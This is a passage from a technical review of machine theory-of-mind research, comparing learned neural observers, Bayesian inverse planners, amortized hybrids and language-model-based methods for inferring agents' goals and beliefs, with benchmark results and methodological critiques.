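The shortcuts in AGENT and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark make this diagnosis plausible. But Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin give no accuracy figures and describe no experiment that separates recognizing patterns from inferring beliefs. Their point about the training data also doesn't explain the original ToMnet's results, since ToMnet responded to swapped objects in qualitatively the same way when it was trained without swaps.

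### How fair the comparisons were

In the main results on AGENT, ToMnet-G and BIPaCK received the same exact descriptions of each scene, so better vision can't explain BIPaCK's advantage. But BIPaCK started with a physics simulator, a planner and the assumption that goals are objects, while ToMnet-G had to learn the equivalent of all three from 1,920 training trials. ToMnet trained on 32 million examples in its main experiments, although each covered only one query step. Shu and colleagues say that training from scratch on AGENT's data alone will not work, and they recommend adding built-in knowledge or other data. ToMnet-G's results therefore show how much the built-in knowledge helps when data is scarce, but not how well a network would do after training on a much wider range of scenes.

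The Bayesian model started with larger advantages on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. Its designers gave it the exact position and identity of everything in the maze and wrote the rules for movement, keys and locks by hand. Video-RNN and the video transformer had only the videos. Still, access to symbolic descriptions does not account for most of the gap. IRENE also had them and was at chance on preferences, while the video transformer did much better without them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also report that a version of their model that extracts the symbolic descriptions from 3D scenes performed similarly.

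They also tuned their model's plausibility scores on 220 synthetic episodes that resembled the test and included implausible endings. The learned observers had no such examples, and Bortoletto and colleagues left the Bayesian model out of their comparison partly for this reason. The objection is reasonable, and the choice of score can matter. When Hein and Diepold used the average error instead of the largest error, the video transformer's score on the instrumental-action test rose from 84.7% to 92.6%. But the same change added only about one point on preferences, so tuning alone is unlikely to explain the Bayesian model's 19-point lead over the video transformer there, let alone its 51-point lead over IRENE.

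The remaining difference is mostly in prior knowledge. The Bayesian models already contained the principles that the tests measure, namely that agents prefer objects, take efficient routes and cannot pass through walls. Cuzzolin asks a related question in a 2026 paper: how can a theory of mind help in rare situations if it also comes from observation? One possibility he considers is giving the machine some of the theory in advance as symbolic knowledge. Supplying knowledge in advance worked on both benchmarks, but it requires designers to know which principles the agents follow.

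### From scripted agents to trained agents

The designers of these benchmarks knew how the agents chose their paths. In AGENT, they assigned each agent a preference and scripted its path as a series of waypoints, with a set way of getting past each kind of obstacle. In the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, rational agents take efficient routes, and irrational agents follow the same routes even though the barriers that made those routes necessary are gone. None of these studies tested an observer on agents trained by reinforcement learning.

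Inverse planners would probably have a smaller lead with trained agents, which can have habits that the planners do not model, such as the wall-following of some of ToMnet's agents. The hierarchical Bayesian model could explain a wall-following agent only by lowering its estimate of the agent's efficiency. It would then predict nearly random movements, although the agent is quite predictable. ToMnet learned the habit from examples, but it is unknown how much this would help in unfamiliar kinds of maze.

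The learned observers' errors are more likely to carry over from scripted agents to trained ones, because the errors came from gaps in the observers' training episodes. An observer that had never watched an agent choose between a near object and a far one would lack that experience with either kind of agent.

Testing observers on trained agents might also change which predictions count as errors. BC-MLP was wrong to expect the agent to return to a familiar place, but only because every goal in the benchmark was an object. The CoinRun agent was heading for one end of the level, so an observer that expected it to go to the familiar place would have been right.

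## Observers that report beliefs and desires explicitly

ToMnet-G had no output for an agent's preference, so its designers had to compare its scores on different types of trial to discover that it was not inferring preferences. The original ToMnet's eight-number character embedding was also hard to interpret until Rabinowitz and colleagues added an information bottleneck. Even then, they had to know the agents' preferences beforehand to tell which dimensions recorded them.

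Training for prediction does not push a network to store a goal in a readable form. Suppose the embedding is e and the first layer of the prediction net multiplies it by a matrix W. For any invertible matrix R, another network could have the embedding Re and the weights WR⁻¹. Since WR⁻¹Re = We, the two networks make identical predictions and have the same loss. One might store the agent's favourite object in a single number, while the other spreads that information over all eight numbers in the embedding and mixes it with the agent's habits.

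### Layers named after mental states

*HiVAE* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) presents an observer with three layers of hidden variables, intended to represent beliefs, desires and intentions. The first layer takes an encoding of the agent's path and the map as input. The second also takes the first layer's output, and the third takes the output of both. A final network uses all three to predict the agent's destination.

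The researchers simulated 100 pedestrians on a map of a real campus with 3,185 locations and recorded 1,000 trips by each. They measured errors with the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the actual destination and 0 for every other location). A perfect prediction scores 0, and spreading the probability evenly over the map scores almost 1.

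| Observer | A quarter of the path seen | 95% of the path seen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HiVAE | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| ToMnet | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Better of two Bayesian models | 0.89 | 0.39 |

This is a large improvement, but it is odd that HiVAE's score hardly changed as the pedestrian approached the destination. An observer would score 0.10 if it always gave the right destination a probability of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Few destinations should be that predictable after a quarter of the distance, and most should be more predictable near the end. HiVAE may have relied on some regularity in the simulated trips. Its test trips came from the same 100 agents as its training trips, and every agent took the shortest path, so trips with the same start and destination could be identical. The significance test used only ten trips.

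Doering and colleagues acknowledge that HiVAE's layers are not tied to actual mental states. Training rewards the layers only for predicting the destination and reconstructing their input, so the "belief" layer could store preferences or anything else that helps. The simulated pedestrians had individual preferences but apparently no false beliefs, which left little for a belief layer to learn. Removing layers made predictions worse, which shows only that the extra layers were useful.

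### Earlier supervised channels

Training part of a network on labels is a more direct way to give it a meaning. Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021), in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, did this with recordings of 75 Minecraft missions in which people searched a damaged building for injured victims. They divided their observer into a belief model, a desire model and an action model. They noted that if all three were neural networks trained together, nothing would ensure that the desire model's output represented an intention. They therefore wrote rules for updating beliefs, used A* search to predict actions, and trained only the desire model, which predicted the next room or victim the person would go to.

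The recordings had no labels for intentions at each moment. To create them, the researchers sampled possible intentions, used A* to find the action each would produce, and trained a second network to infer intentions from actions. They then trained the desire model to predict that network's guesses, combined where possible with where the person went next.

They also aligned ten directions inside the desire model with ten labelled concepts, such as "critical victim in field of view" and how much the person knew about the task. This raised accuracy from 73.0% to 84.0%. Accuracy was 69.2% without the three concepts about the person's knowledge, and 41.2% with only the three concepts about what was in view. The labels made the model easier to interpret and could improve its predictions, but a poor choice of concepts made predictions much worse than using no labels. The test set was a fifth of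 the recordings, or about 15 missions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### How Structured Machine Theory of Mind works

Doering and colleagues later combined learned belief and desire channels in their framework, Structured Machine Theory of Mind. They tested it on simulated pedestrians with 24 possible destinations, four in each of six categories such as food, study and exercise.

Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and a list of the destinations it believes are open. All 24 are actually open, so a pedestrian's only possible false belief is that an open destination is closed. For each trip, the simulator picks a category according to the pedestrian's preferences, then a destination in that category that the pedestrian believes is open. The pedestrian walks there, usually by a route close to the shortest.

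The observer has three encoders, each a small transformer that turns its input into a vector of 64 numbers:

1. The desire encoder reads ten of the pedestrian's other trips and outputs z_d.
2. The recent encoder reads five recent trips and outputs z_r.
3. The path encoder reads the current trip so far and outputs z_τ.

Two heads then estimate the pedestrian's mental state, and a third predicts the destination:

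π̂ = softmax(W_d z_d + c_d)

b̂ = σ(W_b [z_d, z_r] + c_b)

ĝ = softmax(MLP([π̂, b̂, z_τ]))

The desire head outputs π̂, a set of 24 preferences, one for each destination, that sum to 1. The belief head outputs b̂, which gives, for each destination, a separate probability that the pedestrian believes it is open. This head compares usual behaviour with recent behaviour, since a pedestrian who often went to a café but has stopped may believe it has closed. The goal head, a small network written here as MLP, receives only these 48 numbers and the 64 that describe the current path, so it has no direct access to past trips.

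The simulator supplies the correct preferences, beliefs and destination for every training example. After training, the observer needs only the recorded trips. The loss adds the errors of the three heads, weighting the belief error five times as much as the other two. Within the belief error, places the pedestrian believes are closed count five times as much as those believed open, because they are rare. The training set had 2,040 trips by 15 agents, with eight belief patterns in which between zero and five destinations were believed closed.

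### Comparison with an inverse planner

The inverse planner had a considerable advantage in this test because its Boltzmann likelihood, based on each step's remaining distance to the destination, closely matches how the simulator chooses routes. Its prior came from counting the destinations of the same ten past trips. The table shows the percentage of each observer's top predictions that were correct. "Known" agents are those in the training set, tested on new trips.

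| Observer | Half the path, known agents | Half the path, new agents | 90%, known agents | 90%, new agents | Whole path, known agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network given the current path only | 28.0 | 26.5 | 51.5 | 50.6 | 44.4 |
| Network with past trips, no mental-state labels | 31.5 | 28.8 | 47.2 | 45.2 | 45.8 |
| Network with past trips and labels, no bottleneck | 31.5 | 27.5 | 48.8 | 46.0 | 47.9 |
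| Structured observer | 36.3 | 36.1 | 58.5 | 60.4 | 55.6 |
| Inverse planner | 34.8 | 40.4 | 67.7 | 71.3 | 93.1 |

Halfway through a trip, the path usually still fits several destinations, so the estimate of the agent's preferences matters a lot. Counting destinations over ten trips gives only a rough estimate of preferences over 24 destinations. The structured observer can combine those ten trips with what it learned in training about which preferences tend to occur together, and it also receives the five recent trips. This probably explains why it was slightly ahead of the planner, by 36.3% to 34.8%. But the difference is about seven trips out of 480, which could easily be chance, and the planner was ahead by four points on new agents.

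Doering and colleagues call the planner an approximate upper bound on accuracy. It cannot be a strict bound, because the network was more accurate than the planner in the middle of the path. A planner with a better prior would presumably do even better.

The much larger gap at the end of the path has a different cause. The planner multiplies the likelihoods of all the steps, and by the end the whole route is usually close to the shortest one for only one destination. The network averages the vectors for all the steps, so the last point in a 40-point path contributes only a fortieth of the average, and nothing in the input marks it as the end of the trip. The network's accuracy therefore fell from 58.5% to 55.6% when it saw the last tenth of the path, even though that tenth includes the destination itself. The path-only network's accuracy fell by seven percentage points in the same way.

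An end marker or a different way of combining steps might fix this design fault. The fault is weak evidence about whether learned observers in general can identify a goal from a complete path. It also does not fully explain the planner's nine-point lead at 90%, because the trip has not yet ended at that point, although averaging still dilutes the most recent steps.

### New agents and unfamiliar beliefs

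The structured observer was about as accurate on 15 new agents as on the 15 it was trained on. The new agents may have been slightly easier to predict, since naming the most visited destination was right 15.4% of the time for them and 12.3% for the training agents. Even so, the result is good evidence that the observer had not just memorised the training agents' preferences.

The researchers also tested two patterns of belief that were absent from training. In the first, agents believed that two study places and three exercise places were closed. Some training agents had believed each of these places closed, but in other combinations. In the second, agents believed that three food places and two social places were closed, including two that no training agent had believed closed. Across both patterns, with half the path visible, the observer was right 34.4% of the time for known agents and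 38.0% for new ones. The planner scored 34.0% and 39.8%.

None of these tests included a new kind of goal. The new agents had new preferences among the same 24 destinations, and both heads have one output per destination. Doering and colleagues suggest replacing those outputs with a network that scores any candidate place from its description. Such a network could handle a new café, but someone would still have to list the café as a candidate, and a goal such as avoiding a crowd would not fit the list.

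Ni and colleagues tried lists of 44, 11 and 6 intentions in their cooking game. The resulting teams performed similarly, though those using more detailed lists did slightly better. With a coarse list, the method is more likely to group together partners who have different strategies, and the researchers describe this dependence on the list as a limitation.

### What the bottleneck adds

Comparing the structured observer with the network that has labels but no bottleneck separates the effect of the labels from the effect of the design. This network has the same encoders, labels and losses, but its goal head receives z_d and z_r directly. In the main tests, the structured observer was clearly better. On unfamiliar beliefs with half the path visible, for example, it scored 34.4% against 28.5% for known agents and 38.0% against 28.8% for new ones.

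In a second comparison, with five training runs of each network, the network without the bottleneck did better this time. It was right 25.3% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the structured observer, whose results also varied more between runs. When the researchers trained both networks on agents with many more false beliefs, the networks performed about equally well, at 30.2% and 30.5%. The bottleneck therefore does not reliably improve accuracy. Its main advantage is that a user can change the belief or desire estimate and see how the predicted destination changes.

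Labelled channels can carry information that their labels don't describe. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage as predicted values that carry more information than the probability that a concept is present. In the structured observer, the goal loss also adjusts the belief head, so small differences in the reported probability that a café is open could come to carry information about the destination that is unrelated to belief.

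Leakage can make edits misleading. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict from labelled concepts plus an unlabelled vector, much as the goal head uses the vector for the current path. They proved that correcting a wrong concept value without changing the vector can increase the prediction error by an arbitrarily large amount. This can happen because the predictor has learned to interpret the vector together with the concept's usual errors. However, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) found that several designs that allow leakage respond to corrections as well as designs with very little. Edits may therefore still work when there is leakage, but they need to be tested.

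### Changing one belief

Suppose the observer predicts that a pedestrian is heading for a particular café. To ask what the pedestrian would do if it believed the café was closed, a user sets the café's entry in b̂ to 0 and runs the goal head again with the same desire estimate and path vector. In the published test, the researchers also set the other places in the same category to open, so the pedestrian had somewhere else to go.

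They made this change halfway through trips to one of the pedestrian's three favourite destinations. The probability of the actual destination fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points for known agents and 2.4 for new ones. The other places in its category gained about 0.6 points in both cases. When the researchers averaged each agent's results first, so that many trips by one agent did not count as independent evidence, the fall was clear only for new agents.

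The predicted probability fell, as it should have, but by far too little. In this simulator, a pedestrian never chooses a destination it believes is closed, so the probability should have fallen to zero. The goal head had evidently not learned that rule.

Changing desires worked much better. When the researchers replaced π̂ with equal preferences for the four places in another category, the probability of that category rose by an average of 34 points for known agents. A less extreme replacement, made by averaging the observer's own estimates for trips in that category, raised it by 15 points.

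Other tests indicate that the goal head makes little use of beliefs. An observer without the belief channel was within one point of the full version's accuracy. Shuffling the belief estimates changed the predicted destinations by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only about 0.002. Doering and colleagues reply that the channel exists to answer "what if" questions, and that beliefs matter little for accuracy when most places are believed open. This is a fair reason to keep the channel, but its answers to those questions are of limited use if changing the beliefs barely changes the predictions.

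In a stricter test, the researchers gave the simulated agent the same edited belief or desire, let it choose a destination again, and compared its choice with the observer's predictions. The observer's top prediction matched this choice in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the type of edit and the agents. The choice was among the observer's top five predictions in 33% to 47% of cases, compared with 21% expected by chance if all 24 destinations were equally likely. In the original setting with few false beliefs, closing a destination in the belief channel did not lower its probability in this test.

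### How accurate the reported beliefs are

The belief head correctly identified whether pedestrians believed a destination was open or closed 76.1% of the time. Always answering "open" would have been right 86.5% of the time, because pedestrians believed only about 13.5% of destinations were closed.

A better measure is the F1 score for closed destinations, which combines the share of "closed" answers that are correct with the share of closed destinations that the observer identifies. Always answering "open" would score 0%, and always answering "closed" would score 24%. The belief head scored 33% on the validation trips and 39% on the test trips, so it had learned a little about false beliefs.

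The researchers thought the rarity of false beliefs might be the cause, so they trained another version on agents that believed up to half the destinations were closed. F1 rose to 52%, but about 30% of the destinations were now closed, so always answering "closed" would score 46%. Most of the apparent improvement could therefore come from closed destinations being more common, although the goal head responded more strongly to beliefs in this version.

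The available evidence also limits what any observer could infer. A pedestrian's five recent trips leave at least 19 of the 24 destinations unvisited, whatever it believes. The belief head also ignores the current path, so its estimate would not change if a pedestrian walked up to a favourite café and then turned away. Baker and colleagues' food-truck model used this kind of evidence to infer what the student had expected to find.

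### Getting labels for real agents

Since recordings of real behaviour aren't labelled with people's beliefs and desires, Doering and colleagues suggest approximate substitutes. Past destinations are reasonable evidence of desires. For beliefs, researchers could look for people who change their routes only after a public announcement that a service has been disrupted. Such clues would be noisy for any one person but might be good enough in large numbers.

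An observer could also use its own beliefs as labels. In *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation*, Bianco and Ognibene (2022) found that a network predicted others' intentions faster and more accurately when it also learned to predict beliefs from such labels. In a later experiment, in *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*, the largest gain was 1.9 percentage points, from 67.6% to 69.5%.

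Other methods avoid belief labels. *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to report mental states that make the observed actions likely according to a planner. This requires supplying a planner instead of labels. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* learns beliefs as hidden variables and reports that changing them alters the predicted actions in systematic ways. This shows that the variables affect the predictions, but not that they match the agent's beliefs.

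Agents trained by reinforcement learning have no record of their beliefs and desires. The simulator could look these up for the pedestrians, which followed written rules. ToMnet learned to predict a trained agent's belief reports, but those reports came from an output that did not control the agent's actions.

One possible solution is to build the agent with a layer of labelled beliefs inside its policy network, as Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) did in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The policy chooses actions from these beliefs and a second vector, which carries any other information it needs. Because the policy might otherwise rely on that vector alone, training penalises any overlap between the information in the beliefs and the vector. Beliefs read from such a layer would be better labels for an observer, since the policy can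 act on them directly. But the penalty does not force the policy to use them, and the method cannot supply labels for agents already trained without the layer.

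## Faster inverse planning and mixed methods

An inverse planner needs neither labels for mental states nor a population of agents to train on, so speed is much of the case for a learned observer. The slow planner discussed earlier used value iteration, which works out what to do for every goal before the agent moves. Newer methods skip most of that work, and in one maze domain they cut the average time per observed step from 154 seconds to less than one. A trained network is probably still much faster, although no published study appears to have timed both approaches on the same task.

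### Planning only as far as the agent has planned

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) around the assumption that agents don't plan all the way to their goals. An agent searches for a while, sets off towards the most promising state it has found, and searches again when its plan runs out or something unexpected happens. Each search covers a random number of states, 38 on average. It usually explores the states that seem closest to the goal, but sometimes explores others.

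The observer keeps a set of guesses called particles, ten for each goal in the timed tests. Each particle combines a goal with a partial plan the agent might have made to reach it. When the agent acts, the observer extends only the plans that have run out or do not include the current state. It then weights each particle by how well its predicted state matches the real one. In the mazes, the researchers allowed for errors of about a quarter of a square in the agent's position. If a plan puts the agent one square away from its true position, the particle's weight falls by a factor of about 3,000 in one step, so a few steps can be enough to identify the goal.

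The researchers compared SIPS with the value-iteration observer and with an older method called plan recognition as planning. After every step, the older method finds the shortest route from the agent's current state to each goal and adds the steps already taken. It rates a goal as less probable the more this total exceeds the length of the shortest route from the start. The table shows the average time per observed step, including any planning in advance, and how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of an episode. Ranges show separate results for agents that planned perfectly and agents that did not.

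| Domain | Time, SIPS | Time, plan recognition | Time, value iteration | Correct, SIPS | Correct, plan recognition | Correct, value iteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi | 2.6 s | 6.7–7.7 s | 0.16 s | 67% | 100% | 92% |
| Doors, Keys and Gems | 0.86 s | 3.1–3.2 s | 154 s | 74% | 83–100% | 33% |
| Block Words | 4.2 s | 26–39 s | 64 s | 91% | 100% | 56% |
| Intrusion Detection | 28 s | 330–374 s | 1,069 s | 87% | 100% | 5% |

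SIPS was 15 to 180 times faster than value iteration in the three large domains and 16 times slower in the taxi problem, which has only 125 states. The two programs ran on different computers and in different programming languages, so these ratios are rough. But SIPS also examined 19 to 119 times fewer states in the large domains, a count that doesn't depend on the computer.

Plan recognition was the most accurate method, but it took 2 to 12 times as much computation as SIPS. Its weakness is that it assumes the agent can still reach its goal. In one example, an agent whose goal was a blue gem used its only key on the first of two doors and got stuck. Plan recognition then gave all three gems equal probability, and a value-iteration observer gave the red one the highest probability. SIPS correctly gave blue the highest probability, but it needed 30 particles per goal and an extra procedure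 that brings back goals the observer has dropped. The researchers left that procedure out of the timed tests because it is hard to tune and can require more planning, so the times in the table don't include the extra computation needed to handle badly failed plans.

Rabinowitz and colleagues published no timings for ToMnet, but a network of that size should need only milliseconds per prediction. If it takes 5 milliseconds, it is about 30,000 times faster than value iteration in Doors, Keys and Gems, but only about 170 times faster than SIPS. The advantage over SIPS hardly matters there to someone who can wait a second for an answer. In Intrusion Detection, ToMnet would still be more than 5,000 times faster than SIPS, which takes 28 seconds per step and is too slow for many uses.

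### Working backwards from a snapshot

In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) infer an agent's goals from a single picture, which shows where the agent is but not how it got there. The likelihood of the picture depends on every path the agent could have taken through that point. An earlier method by Lopez-Brau and colleagues simulated whole paths from possible starting points and discarded those that missed the agent's observed position. It used more than 300,000 paths per goal in a 7-by-7 grid.

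The newer method samples paths from the observed square in both directions, forwards to the goal and backwards to where the agent might have come from, so every path includes that square. The idea comes from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera because most rays from a lamp never reach the camera. When stepping backwards, the method is more likely to pick squares from which an agent with that goal would probably have moved to the current one, and it reweights the path to correct for this bias. It also divides each path's contribution by the path's length, because a snapshot of a longer path is less likely to show any particular step.

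This gave good results with ten samples per goal, and the paper describes the method as up to 30,000 times more efficient. That figure compares the number of samples each group chose to use, not the running time or the computation needed to reach the same accuracy. With ten samples each on the small grid, the old method's average error was 0.063 and the new one's was 0.026. (The error is half the sum of the differences between the estimated and near-exact probabilities.) Sampling error usually falls with the square root of the number of samples, so the old method would need about 60 samples, six times as many, to match the new one's error.

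The advantage is larger in harder problems. In one task, the picture showed letter blocks someone had left half arranged, and sometimes none of even 1,000 simulated attempts matched it. Chandra and colleagues also avoid planning in advance by running A* backwards from each goal and reusing the distances it finds. The running time still grows in proportion to the number of goals.

### Networks that propose and planners that check

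A network can also speed up an explicit model without replacing it. The network proposes hypotheses that look promising, and the model calculates how well each one explains the agent's behaviour. An importance weight corrects for the network's preferences:

w(h) = P(h) × P(actions | h) / q(h)

Here q(h) is the probability that the network proposes hypothesis h. The observer adds up the weights for each hypothesis and rescales the totals to sum to 1.

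Suppose the agent in the nine-square corridor has taken one step left, so the exact posterior for object A is 0.88. A badly trained network proposes A only 10% of the time. Out of 100 proposals, about 10 will be A, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.88 / 0.1, or 4.4. The other 90 will be B, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.12 / 0.9, or 0.067. The weights total 44 for A and 6 for B, so the estimate for A is 44/50, or 0.88. Without the weighting, the same network would give an estimate of 0.1, and running it again would not help.

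If the network's proposals are poor, the observer needs more of them. With only ten proposals, there is a 35% chance that A never comes up, in which case the observer becomes certain of B. If the network proposed A once in a thousand times, the observer would need about 3,000 proposals for a 95% chance of considering it. If the network never proposed A, more samples would not help. The weights correct only the network's errors, so if the planner is wrong about how the agent behaves, more samples bring the estimate closer to the planner's wrong answer.

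Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used this method for their simulated drone. Their planner makes thousands of random choices on the way to a path, so there is no practical formula for the probability of a path given a goal. They estimate it by proposing the hidden choices u and averaging a ratio over K proposals:

p̂(path | goal) = (1/K) Σₖ p(uₖ, path | goal) / q(uₖ)

The estimate is correct on average as long as q is above zero wherever the true posterior is. Its variance grows as q differs more from the posterior. In a test with a drone, one version of the method used a network to propose the drone's waypoint, and two others drew waypoints at random. With similar running times, about 115 milliseconds per sample, only the version with the network inferred the goal accurately.

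The savings can be larger when agents reason about each other. Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, simulated an agent, Alice, that wants to put two particular blocks side by side. With ten blocks, there are 45 possible pairs. A second agent, Bob, wants either to help or to hinder Alice but doesn't know which pair Alice wants. To tell whether Bob is helping, an observer has to work out what Bob thinks Alice is doing, which gives 90 combinations of pair and intention.

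A network proposed pairs of blocks as Alice's possible goals, and a planner evaluated them. Considering 6 of the 90 combinations came close to the accuracy of exact inference, while random proposals did much worse. The network alone identified Alice's goal only about 17% of the time, compared with 2% expected by chance. The rest of the accuracy came from weighting the proposals. A ToMnet trained to infer Bob's goal directly improved more slowly during each episode and levelled off at a lower accuracy.

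In a second test, three simulated cars met at a junction and the observer had to predict each driver's next action. With nine hypotheses, the mixed method was about as accurate as exact inference, which required 72. ToMnet never correctly predicted that a driver would honk to warn another. The mixed method also outperformed ToMnet when the researchers added a fourth car or an inattentive driver, neither of which was in the training episodes.

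The mixed method had an advantage in the comparison because most of the agents used the same planner and the same kind of inference that it used to check hypotheses, while ToMnet had to learn both from recordings. Jha and colleagues also counted hypotheses instead of seconds, so their 15-fold and 8-fold reductions leave out the time the network takes.

### Learning the planner and inferring the reward

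Proposals from a network don't help if agents make systematic mistakes that the planner doesn't model. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried the opposite mixture, in which a network learns how agents plan and a separate calculation infers the reward.

The simulated agents had biases such as overconfidence, short planning horizons and a weakness for immediate rewards. One agent sets out for a large reward but stops at a small one on the way because it is close. A Boltzmann observer would probably conclude that the agent preferred the small reward. An observer that had learned how such agents plan could recognise that the agent wanted the large reward and gave in to temptation.

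The learned planner is a value iteration network, a design from *Value Iteration Networks* (2016) whose layers imitate the sweeps of value iteration. Its input is a map and a reward function, and its output is a policy. Training has two stages:

1. On tasks with known rewards, the researchers adjust the network's weights until its policies match those of the agents.
2. On new tasks, they fix the weights and adjust the reward until the network's policy matches the observed one.

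*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) repeats the comparison with a newer learned method. It reports that the original experiment used 7,000 tasks with known rewards and 1,000 whose rewards had to be inferred.

The method uses known rewards because behaviour alone reveals nothing about rewards if the planner can be any function. For example, a planner that ignores its reward and always produces the observed behaviour fits every reward function equally well. An agent that perfectly maximises a reward also behaves the same as one that perfectly minimises its negative. Shah and colleagues also tried a version without known rewards, which instead assumes that agents are close to optimal.

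In their experiments, learning the planner led to better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But replacing an exact planner with a neural approximation lost far more accuracy than learning gained, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the agent gave more accurate estimates, though better neural planners could change that.

With trained agents, the method would also have the same problem as ToMCAT's reward labels. If someone trained the planner on the CoinRun agent and labelled the agent's reward as reaching the coin, the planner would learn to associate that reward with running to the end of the level. It might then predict the agent's movements very well while still inferring the wrong reward.

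### Language models that write the model

Language models can do some of the work of specifying an inverse planner. Ying and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the translator in NIPE, their obstacle-course system. It was good enough in that role for NIPE's probabilities to have a correlation of 0.93 with people's ratings across 18 scenarios, though it was nearly useless at inferring goals by itself. When the researchers asked language models for the ratings directly, the correlation was only 0.10 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4.

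In one scenario, a silver trophy is three steps south of a player called Alice and a bronze trophy is five steps south. Alice walks four steps south. People and NIPE inferred that she wanted the bronze trophy, because she had already passed the silver one. Both language models favoured silver. These models are several generations old, and current ones may well get this right, so the size of the gap is mostly of historical interest. As in the food-truck study, the figures measure only agreement with people.

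*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for nearly all of the inverse planning. The language model proposes possible goals, beliefs and observations, estimates each probability used in Bayes' rule, and chooses which variables to include. AutoToM starts with a Bayesian model that covers only the latest moment and has as few variables as possible. It scores this model by the negative entropy of its answer, minus 0.02 for each hidden variable, and adds variables or earlier moments until the score is high enough.

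In one story, a monkey damages some roses while the florist isn't looking, and the florist starts arranging them. A model with only observations and beliefs gives a probability of 0.50 that the florist thinks the roses are fresh, for a score of −0.73. Adding the florist's goal and actions raises the probability to 0.97 and the score to −0.20, so AutoToM stops adding to the model.

AutoToM, using GPT-4o as its language model, answered 80.9% of questions correctly across five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone and 82.7% for a version with hand-specified models. On questions about goals in one household benchmark, AutoToM scored 62%, while GPT-4o scored 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. AutoToM used about 11,300 tokens (word fragments) and 30 calls to the language model per question. If the calls ran one after another and each took a second, an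 answer would take half a minute, about as long as SIPS took per step in its slowest domain.

An observer that proposes its own hypotheses could in principle suggest a goal that its designers never considered. These tests don't show whether AutoToM can do that, because the questions came with a list of possible answers. Zhang and colleagues also report that it sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses or misjudges likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to suggest hypotheses and judge how likely each action is under them. It calls the model separately for every hypothesis at every step, so the computation it needs grows with the number of hypotheses, as it does for an ordinary planner.

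*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) drops the planner. A language model writes short programs that might describe the agent's behaviour, and the method weights them using Bayes' rule. Each program assigns probability 1 − ε to one action per step and divides ε equally among the others. With five actions and ε set to 0.05, each step that one program predicts correctly and another gets wrong multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 76. This should suit agents with habits, such as the wall-following agents in ToMnet's experiments, because "keep the wall on your left" is a short program. However, a program can predict an agent's behaviour without identifying any goal.

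MindZero, the 2026 method that trains a model with a planner instead of belief labels, returns to amortized inference. Once trained, the model should make each inference faster than a system that runs a planner every time.

### Tests on agents trained by reinforcement learning

No one appears to have tested any of these methods on goals that agents learned through trial and error. The agents in these studies were mostly planners, simulated drones, people or characters in stories.

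Zhi-Xuan and colleagues came closest to testing inverse planning on trained agents when they ran SIPS on what they call Boltzmann-rational RL agents. It ranked the true goal first 58% of the time in Doors, Keys and Gems and 82% in Block Words. On agents that matched SIPS's planning model, it scored 73% and 87%. On plans made by five people, it scored between 73% and 79%. Despite their name, the RL agents probably got their policies from value iteration with a known goal, as the paper's other Boltzmann agents did. If so, they resemble ToMnet's planning agents more than its trained ones. The lower score in Doors, Keys and Gems still shows that SIPS loses accuracy when agents choose actions differently from its planning model.

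Chandra and colleagues used a controller trained by reinforcement learning to balance a pole on a moving cart. The goal was known, and they inferred from a single picture how fast the cart and pole were moving. Their example still shows that an explicit observer can use a trained policy in place of a planner. With one trained policy for each candidate goal, the observer could apply Bayes' rule as usual and account for habits that no planner would predict. Training those policies would take time, as it did for the methods that Shamir and Mirsky compared with GRAML. The same kind of training might also have given the observed agent different habits, as it did with ToMnet's wall-following agents.
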